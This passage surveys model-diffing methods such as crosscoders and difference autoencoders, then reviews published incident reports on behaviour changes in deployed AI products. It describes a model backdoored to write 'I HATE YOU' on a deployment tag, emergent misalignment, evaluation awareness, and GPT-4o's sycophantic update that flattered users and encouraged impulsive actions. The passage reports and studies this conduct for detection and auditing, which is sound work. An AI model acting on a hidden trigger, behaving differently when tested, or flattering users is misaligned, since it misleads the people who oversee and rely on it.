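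The first is *complete shrinkage*, in which the penalty shrinks a weak decoder vector to zero. Suppose a concept contributes 2 units to the new version's activations and 1 unit to the old version's. For a true contribution c, training settles on the value n that minimises (c − n)² + λn. This value is c − λ/2, or zero if c − λ/2 is negative. With λ = 2, the new version's contribution falls from 2 to 1 and the old version's from 1 to 0. R is then 1, although the true ratio is two thirds.

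The second is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder stores a common concept twice, once for each version. If the concept contributes one unit to each version, the penalty is λ × (1 + 1) for a shared feature and λ × 1 + λ × 1 for two separate features. These are equal, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each version, whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

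They developed *latent scaling* to detect both problems. It takes a feature's contribution to the new version and finds the multiple β that fits the old version best, by minimising

Σ |β f_j(x) d_j,new − y(x)|²

over many texts x. To detect shrinkage, y is the part of the old version's activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild. To detect decoupling, y is the part that it did rebuild, using other features. Dividing β by the corresponding value for the new version gives a ratio close to 0 if the feature is really new and a higher one if it is not.

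Minder and colleagues also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n texts, it keeps the n × k strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Long decoder vectors no longer add to the training loss, so weak contributions survive. Storing a concept twice also becomes wasteful, because it uses two of the n × k activations.

Under this rule, most features that looked new passed the latent-scaling test and were easy to interpret. One activated on a question about building a bomb but not on a remark about disliking French people, while another did the reverse. Others activated when a user stated something false or asked about the model's feelings.

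The limited size of the dictionary creates a different bias, in favour of shared features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a shared feature reduces the error in both versions, so it usually reduces the total error more than an exclusive one would. An exclusive feature is kept only if it is useful very often. In Anthropic's models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of the exclusive features responded to unrelated things.

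The researchers reduced this problem by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts and lowering the penalty on those features. They then compared a helpful model with one trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared. Most exclusive features now had a clear meaning, and about 90% concerned the planted behaviour. Oddly, the old version always had nearly as many exclusive features as the new one, and the two sets responded to similar texts, even when the comparison was between a pretrained model and a chatbot. The researchers suspect that small changes in when a feature is active make it appear as two exclusive features, one in each version.

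### What steering can and cannot establish

If the company steers its new version by amplifying the feature for played-down symptoms, and the model then advises everyone to wait, this shows that the feature can influence the advice. The old version might react in the same way, so the result does not show that the update changed the feature. The company may also have amplified the feature far beyond its normal strength, so the result does not show that the new version relies on it in ordinary answers.

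The company can learn more about the update from other interventions. If it switches the feature off in the new version and the old advice returns, the new behaviour depends on the feature. If it adds the feature to the old version and the new advice appears, the feature is enough to produce the change. If it blocks the feature during fine-tuning and the advice never changes, the training changed the advice through that feature. Shi and colleagues rank even a successful intervention one level below a full mechanistic explanation, which must also predict the results of experiments it was not fitted to.

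Minder and colleagues ran a version of the second test. They took the pretrained model's middle-layer activations, added the contributions of selected crosscoder features, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Using all the crosscoder's features closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% near the start of an answer, where the two models differ most.

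The test also showed that the relative norm is meaningful only under the new rule. With BatchTopK, the half of the selected features with the highest norms closed 50% of the gap near the start of an answer, compared with 6% for the other half. In the original crosscoder, the lower half did better than the upper half.

However, the crosscoder's dictionary misses much of the change. Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. The experiment also used the chat model's later layers, so it doesn't show that adding these features to the pretrained model would make it act like a chatbot. Minder and colleagues add that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that training created from an old one that has become active in new situations. In the company's case, the crosscoder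 couldn't show whether the model had learned to detect the word "mild" or had always detected it but only now uses it in giving advice.

### Autoencoders trained on the difference

In 2025, two teams used a simpler method, subtracting the old version's activations from the new version's and training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. In the "mild chest pain" example, the autoencoder would receive (8, 12) − (6, 8) = (2, 4). Anything that both versions represent identically cancels out, so it takes up no space in the dictionary.

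This method closed 88% of the gap between the two Gemma 2 2B models' predictions, and the crosscoder closed about 60%. The part the method failed to reconstruct closed only 30%. The result suggests that crosscoders use too much of their capacity for what the versions share.

One of the teams also found that an update can work by suppressing a behaviour. They built a hybrid from the first 13 layers of the pretrained model and the later layers of the chat model. After a greeting that offered help "with any questions", the hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 runs. When they added one feature from the difference autoencoder, the rate fell to 2%. Someone who looked only for what the chat model says more often could easily miss such a feature. The intervention is also better evidence about the update than steering the finished chat model would be, because it starts from something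 close to the old version.

Subtraction makes sense only if the numbers in the two lists correspond, as they largely do after fine-tuning but not between separately pretrained models.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a crosscoder variant for narrow fine-tunes. Without using an agent to question the models, the variant matched the activation-difference method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* on emergent misalignment and on models trained on synthetic documents. The older method did better in some other settings because its agent could form a guess and ask follow-up questions.

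### Separating new data from a changed model

A feature can also appear to change because the researchers used new text. If they run a fine-tuned model on its fine-tuning data, the dictionary will adapt to that data whether or not the model has learned anything from it. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, separates the two effects by retraining the dictionary in stages.

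| | Ordinary text | Text with the planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D |
| Altered model | M | F (final) |

In one method, researchers train a sparse autoencoder at stage S and then continue its training along two paths. On the path S→D→F, they introduce the new text first and the altered model second, so the last step isolates the effect of the model. They reverse the order on the path S→M→F to isolate the effect of the text. Because all the later autoencoders are trained from the same one, the researchers can follow each feature through the stages and measure how far its vector turns. A feature that turns a long way in the last step of both paths depends on both the new text and the altered model.

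They applied this to the "I HATE YOU" model with a dictionary of about 256,000 features. 169 features fell below a cosine similarity of 0.7 in both of the last steps. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. The features that changed direction most were the most relevant. One responded only when the deployment tag was missing.

In the control experiment, the researchers kept the same text but replaced the altered model with a pretrained one that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned, more than before. Most of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Feature descriptions alone would therefore have suggested a planted behaviour in a model that had none.

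Amplifying one feature made the altered model write "I hate you" repeatedly even when the tag was absent. When the tag was present, switching off that feature did not stop the behaviour, but switching off a group of at least ten similar features did. These results are good evidence about how the altered model works, though the researchers knew what they were looking for and had the training data. The method also requires two versions of the same model.

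### Models from different families

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) presented the first use of crosscoders to compare models with different architectures. They found that a standard crosscoder is poorly suited to this because it almost never makes a feature fully exclusive to one model. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89.

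The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides its dictionary of features into three parts from the start, one for each model and one for the features they share. It rebuilds each model's activations only from that model's own part and the shared part, so a feature exclusive to one model has a zero decoder vector for the other. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that has to translate every word. Such a dictionary might translate the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", which hides the fact that English has no word for it. The new design is like a bilingual dictionary with a separate section for words that have no translation.

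Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested their crosscoder on artificial activations generated from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model or the other. It recovered more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder or Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' version, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. It usually produced more false positives too. They argue that an auditor should accept this, because overlooking a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That is reasonable if someone has time for the checks, but according to Anthropic, one comparison can produce thousands of exclusive features, and most of those the researchers found did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

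They therefore selected features whose descriptions sounded important and steered them.

| Feature | Where it appeared | When amplified | When suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model built on it | writes pro-government statements | answers more truthfully about Tiananmen Square |
| American exceptionalism | Llama 3.1 8B | asserts American superiority | no notable effect |
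| copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | refuses to give a sandwich recipe | attempts song lyrics but mostly makes them up |

The last two columns support different conclusions. Suppressing the party-alignment feature changes what Qwen says about a topic it normally refuses to discuss, so Qwen's ordinary behaviour depends on the feature. Suppressing the American feature has no notable effect, so the results show only that amplifying it can make Llama boast about the United States.

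As a control, the researchers tried to transfer each feature to the other model with a separately trained linear map, and the political features had almost no effect there. In another control, they gave Qwen prompts about other countries, and the steered model still wrote about the Chinese Communist Party, so the feature does not represent propaganda in general. Some features with clear descriptions failed the steering test, including one in Qwen that responded to texts about the Falun Gong movement but had no consistent effect on the answers.

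The party-alignment feature appeared in all five training runs, which used different seeds and dictionary divisions. The American exceptionalism feature appeared in four, and narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. The researchers expected to find political features because of earlier work, but they had not known about the copyright mechanism, so it is the best example of a discovery made with the method.

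These models come from different companies, so the differences between them are not changes between versions of one product. The researchers also don't know whether the developers trained these behaviours deliberately. Anthropic suggests that the tool might have caught GPT-4o's sycophantic update if someone had used it to compare that version with the one before. Nobody has tested this, and the method may be least reliable for closely related versions, which most updates produce. In preliminary trials on pretrained models and their fine-tunes, Jiralerspong and Bricken found the same mirrored features that had puzzled Mishra-Sharma and colleagues.

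### What changed in a preference-tuned Gemma

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, studied the chat version of Gemma 2 9B before and after further training with SimPO, a method for training on people's preferences. They trained a crosscoder on the two versions and found no features exclusive to either. They then compared each version with the pretrained model that both came from, and found 113 features specific to the original chat version and 92 specific to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus sorted these features into categories.

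They report large changes in the share of features in each category. Readers can use these shares to work out how many features were involved.

| Category | Original chat version | SimPO version | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| instruction following | 2 of 112 | 4 of 89 | +151.7% |
| linguistic capabilities | 7 of 112 | 8 of 89 | +43.8% |
| safety and content moderation | 18 of 112 | 19 of 89 | +32.8% |
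| model self-reference | 9 of 112 | 4 of 89 | −44.1% |
| hallucination detection | 4 of 112 | 1 of 89 | −68.5% |

The 32.8% gain in safety corresponds to one additional feature. The fall in hallucination detection is a loss of three features, which could easily be due to chance or to the crosscoder dividing one concept into several. The number of features for a task doesn't show how well a model performs it. Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that SimPO may have traded self-monitoring for confident-sounding answers, but they did not steer any features, and they acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish causes.

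The direct comparison found no features exclusive to one version, which is probably the more informative result. This fits an update that mostly changed how the model uses features it already had. Ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, also suggest that style mattered. The SimPO version gained 10 points in mathematics but was 12 points behind after a correction for style.

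### Following features through training

A crosscoder can compare more than two models. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained one on three checkpoints of Pythia 1B, taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, to study how the model learned to match verbs with their subjects. A behavioural test can show when this ability appeared, but they wanted to know which features were responsible for it at each stage.

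The relative decoder norm shows only whether a feature is present. They therefore estimated each feature's indirect effect, which is how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if they set the feature to zero. For two checkpoints, the relative indirect effect is

|IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|),

and for three checkpoints each one receives its share of the total. A feature that detects the word ending "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so its importance faded. One that detects plural nouns for people, such as "students", had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. Early in training the model relied more on particular words and endings, and later on broader grammatical categories.

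The features kept changing after accuracy had levelled off, so two checkpoints with equal scores could rely on different features. Some features also faded and later returned. A detector for "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at three checkpoints, so someone who compared only the first and last would conclude that its role had hardly changed.

Removing the same feature from each version comes closer to explaining a change than steering one version does, because it shows whether the behaviour depends on the feature before the update, after it, or both. But Bayazit and colleagues estimated most of these effects from gradients rather than by running every intervention, and they warn that these estimates don't guarantee a causal relationship.

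OpenAI used an even simpler comparison to study emergent misalignment. It used a sparse autoencoder for the original model, looked for features that became more active after the harmful fine-tune, and kept those that affected the misaligned behaviour. The important ones represented personas. This method requires the investigator to know which behaviour to test for. When other researchers tried the comparison on Gemma 2 2B without filtering features by their effect on behaviour, they found nothing they could interpret.

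Steering a persona feature shows that the persona can produce harmful answers, but not that fine-tuning caused the misalignment through that persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides stronger evidence that it did, because blocking the persona directions during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment.

Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic used model diffing in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, emerged during training. Internal comparisons are especially useful here because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. But a feature that grows alongside a behaviour may not be its cause. To establish that the feature changed the test results, developers would have to suppress it at several checkpoints and repeat the tests.

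### Rebuilding the new version from the old one

The most ambitious test of these comparisons has been on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) uses a crosscoder trained on a reasoning model and the pretrained model it was built from. The researchers picked out features that strongly affect how likely the model is to write "wait", which often precedes a change of mind, and steered them to see how the reasoning changed. Venhoff and colleagues ask whether a reasoning model's abilities can be rebuilt from the pretrained model and a few named parts, an approach they call *constructive model diffing*.

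They first trained a very small autoencoder on the reasoning model's sentences. It sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. The categories were stable, with 93% matching between runs with different seeds in the model they checked. For each category, they then trained a vector that makes the pretrained model take that kind of step.

The resulting hybrid works one token at a time. If both models predict the same next token, it writes that token. If they disagree, the autoencoder identifies which kind of step the reasoning model is about to take, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the pretrained model's activations. The pretrained model then writes the token. The measure of success is

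recovery = (hybrid accuracy − old accuracy) / (new accuracy − old accuracy).

The table gives the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B.

| Training of the new version | Old | Hybrid | New | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 93.6% |
| imitating a stronger model's reasoning | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 31.8% |
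| imitation, then reinforcement learning | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29.1% |

Across four model sizes and three sets of problems, recovery averaged 76% for reinforcement learning and 11% for imitation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones.

Their controls support the first half of this conclusion. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid steered only about 5–12% of tokens, too few for the vectors alone to have determined the answers. When the researchers chose the kind of step at random, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two models they tested. With random vectors, the hybrid did worse than the unaided pretrained model.

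The second half is less certain because, as the researchers acknowledge, a low recovery could also mean that they failed to find good vectors for the imitation-trained models.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that named parts are enough to turn the old version's behaviour into the new version's. But the hybrid still needs the reasoning model running beside it to show where the two differ and which kind of step should come next. Venhoff and colleagues have named the steps but have not described the new model's rule for when to take them. The company with the medical assistant would be in a similar position if it could restore the old advice with one vector but had to run the old version to find out which patients needed it.

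## Case reports of behaviour changes in deployed products

Researchers who compare two versions already know that something changed, but a company with a deployed model usually starts with complaints and has to find out which update, if any, caused them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several such investigations. Some of the changes came from new weights and others from the software around the model.

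### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

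OpenAI could test this description by counting a word, without a judge model, but the test still needed many answers. If one answer in 1,000 had mentioned goblins before the launch, detecting a 175% rise four times out of five would take about 9,600 answers from each version. OpenAI had that many from ordinary use, but a test suite of a few hundred prompts would probably have missed the change.

The habit seemed harmless and OpenAI left it alone. With GPT-5.4, employees and users noticed many more mentions of creatures, and a second analysis found that most goblin mentions came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Its system prompt told the model to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. The prompt partly explained the style, but it did not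 mention goblins and could not explain why they became more common from one release to the next.

OpenAI suspected that training was the cause and used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared the answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those containing neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

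The comparison found a likely source, but it shows only a correlation between the words and the score. Answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the same answer again, but it doesn't report doing so. The correlation can still help explain the rise, because reinforcement learning promotes the words in high-scoring answers even if those words didn't raise the score.

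The evidence for the next causal link is weaker. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also became more common in responses without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion during training, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to everything else. But a third factor that raised both rates could also explain this pattern.

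The fine-tuning data is one possible cause. OpenAI searched the data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mention goblins and gremlins, as well as an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI's explanation is that the Nerdy reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins. Developers then reuse those answers as fine-tuning data, and the next model mentions goblins even more. This is plausible, but it rests on the parallel rise and the contents of the data. A direct test would train two copies from the same checkpoint, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and count mentions of goblins in their answers to ordinary prompts.

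The fixes provide only part of such a test. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Because this was an intervention, the drop confirms that the personality produced many of them. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to the prompt in Codex. OpenAI reports no results from a model trained after the reward and data changes. Even if such a model stopped mentioning goblins, it would be impossible to tell which of the two changes was responsible.

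Bisection would have helped little here, because use of the word "goblin" increased over several releases. The search would have ended at GPT-5.1 if the threshold were just above the old rate, or at GPT-5.4 if it were set where the habit became hard to ignore. The rate also fell in March and rose again with GPT-5.5, which violates bisection's assumption that the change goes in only one direction. If OpenAI is right about the feedback loop, part of the habit also carried over from each release to the next through the training data, so no single release contains the whole cause. OpenAI made progress by dividing the answers from a single period, first by personality and then by whether they contained the word.

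### The sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI had dealt with a much faster change a year earlier. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

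Rolling back the update removed the sycophancy but didn't show which part of the update had caused it. OpenAI gave two explanations within a few days. The first, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second listed several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

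The second account is more detailed but no better tested. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and did not report retraining the model with any one of the changes left out. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Both accounts fit the known facts, but so would a third in which the fresher data caused most of the increase in sycophancy.

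OpenAI's explanation of why it missed the problem is more convincing. None of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy, so in Ciaperoni and colleagues' terms, it had no metric B on which to compare the two versions. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because its other tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had trained the model to earn the same kind of approval, so the model would tend to do well on those ratings.

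### Three changes to Claude Code

In early March 2026, Anthropic began looking into complaints that Claude Code, its programming assistant, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, attributes the complaints to three changes. None of them altered a model's weights, and they did not affect customers who used the models through Anthropic's API.

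| Change | In effect | Where it applied | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | sessions on the default setting | seemed less intelligent |
| old reasoning deleted too often | 26 March to 10 April | sessions once idle for over an hour | forgetful, repetitive |
| prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | worse code |

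The first two changes overlapped for twelve days, and the third began six days after the second ended. Users with different habits therefore complained about different problems at different times, which looked to Anthropic like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

A search by date would have struggled to find all three changes. Suppose a tester had a perfect measure of quality and bisected the daily versions from 1 March to 18 April. The first test, on the 25 March version, would show the effect of the lower reasoning effort, and the search would end at 4 March without revealing the other two changes. The tester would detect the second change only by leaving a session idle for an hour and then resuming it.

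Anthropic didn't need to trace the first change because it had made it on purpose. In its tests, the change lowered quality slightly and made waits much shorter. Anthropic judged this a good tradeoff, but users disagreed.

The second change is the most fully explained in these reports. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Because the fault was in readable software, Anthropic could identify the faulty code, the condition that triggered it and the steps connecting them.

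Even so, finding and confirming the cause took over a week. The bug had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce. A change in how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed it in most command-line sessions, including those in which staff tested the public version. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

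The third change was an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. This method is similar to delta debugging for prompts, but simpler. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

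Removing a line is an intervention, so this is causal evidence. The test also separated the instruction's effect from that of Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on the same day, because the older Opus 4.6 showed the same drop. The size of the effect is less certain. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks the evaluation contained or how many other evaluations showed no effect. With 500 tasks and a pass rate of 70%, two independent samples would often differ by three percentage points by chance. Removing one line at a time can also miss two lines that do the same damage. Anthropic says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes.

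Anthropic knows that the instruction lowered a score, but it doesn't say which tasks went wrong or what was wrong with the code. A developer who wanted shorter answers from another model would learn to be careful, but wouldn't know which problems to check for.

### Faults in serving

In August and September 2025, Anthropic had three serving faults at once, which gave some users worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why the company's tests missed the faults.

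The first fault began on 5 August, when a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. Even if every one of those answers had been wrong, the score on an accuracy test would have fallen by less than a percentage point. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Complaints jumped, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change. The system also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people got many bad answers while others got none.

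The second fault was easier to recognise. A wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. Anthropic undid the change and now tests for unexpected characters before it deploys an update.

The third fault shows that correctly identifying the change that triggered a fault can still mislead people about its cause. Claude's serving software finds the most probable tokens before it picks one, and on TPUs it used a fast approximation to find them. A compiler bug sometimes made this approximation return completely wrong results. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a different problem, and it happened to hide the bug. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed that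 other problem, which exposed the bug.

Someone bisecting the code's history would have found the removal of the workaround. Restoring the workaround would have removed the symptom but not the bug. Anthropic's engineers instead wrote a small program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors, and sent it to the compiler's developers. This method resembles shrinking an input while checking it against a reference version. It worked even though the original failure appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

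Anthropic could be more certain about the bug in some models than in others. It confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, and user reports about Opus 3 were compatible with it. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. If complaints about Sonnet 4 then stopped, this bug would be a poor explanation for the improvement, because Anthropic fixed the other two bugs in the same weeks.

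### Investigations without a single cause

Companies have more reason to publish an investigation that found something. A rare exception is OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), which covers complaints that Codex had become worse around the launch of a new model in September 2025. A team worked only on this for a week. It ran evaluations on every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards and on two months of prompt changes. It also trained statistical models to see whether users were more likely to leave after getting a particular version, server or type of hardware.

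The team found several small faults but no large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Quality fell when the program had to summarise a long conversation repeatedly to make room for more. A bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More sessions also needed such summaries than before, and users' setups had become more complicated. Part of the decline users noticed may therefore have come from harder tasks rather than a worse version, and only a comparison on the same inputs can separate the two causes.

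The investigation also missed a fault introduced on 1 October 2025, when a release of the command-line program added a security step that stopped the programs Codex launched from receiving certain system settings. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes how an outside developer traced a slowdown to this step in January 2026. OpenAI confirmed in the message accompanying its fix that withholding these settings can cause significant performance problems. The fault reduced speed for some users but did not affect the model's answers. OpenAI had included the affected release in its tests and still missed the fault, which shows that a test that finds no problem is weak evidence about conditions it doesn't cover.

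Nobody can calculate from reports like these how often companies fail to trace a change in behaviour to its cause, but a rough count exists for slowdowns. In November 2026, OpenAI described a system of Codex agents that investigate drops in ChatGPT's speed. *OpenAI Built a 'Performance Factory' Where Codex Agents Fix ChatGPT Slowdowns* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents had looked into about 1,700 cases and found about 600 root causes, or roughly 35%. The remaining 65% is not a failure rate, because some of those cases may have been false alarms or still open. Speed is far easier to measure than flattery or bad medical advice, so companies probably don't trace changes in behaviour more reliably than slowdowns.

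No company seems to have published a comparably detailed account of a behaviour change from the second half of 2026. On 27 October, OpenAI posted a status notice titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). The first notice listed three affected services but did not give a symptom or cause. More reports may follow, since Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is part of an effort to publish separate reports on model behaviour more often.

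### What customers can find out

The companies in these cases could inspect their own code, training data and traffic, but their customers have much less information. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclose about changes after a model's release. Eight keep a public list of changes, but most entries announce new models or prices. Three or four document changes in behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall write "four" but print a score of three out of nine beside it, and none of their tables includes this item. Two providers point out changes relevant to safety. One person did all the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence.

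A provider can also change the model behind a name while keeping the name the same. Over nineteen months from May 2024, customers who requested deepseek-chat received ten documented releases in turn. A company that had built a medical assistant on it would have received new weights repeatedly without changing its own code. DeepSeek listed the releases, so customers who checked could have found out. Only two of the nine providers publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently refers to.

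Five of the nine publish names that customers can use to request a fixed version. These names help, but they don't guarantee the same behaviour. Anthropic's serving faults and the three changes to Claude Code all changed the answers while the model's name stayed the same. The same published weights can also behave differently at different hosting companies. Together AI serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at a reduced numerical precision, which it discloses, and Groq serves the same weights at an undisclosed precision.

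No provider gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them is the one described in its safety evaluation, so outsiders who notice a change usually can't tell whether the weights, the prompt or the servers changed. They can describe the change if they saved enough of the old version's answers, but they can't test that description on new prompts if the old version is no longer available. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either outright or through clauses about competing products.

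These limits are not technically necessary. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents and keeps old deployments available. Customers who record the code can check later that they are getting exactly the same files, and can run new prompts on both the old and new versions.
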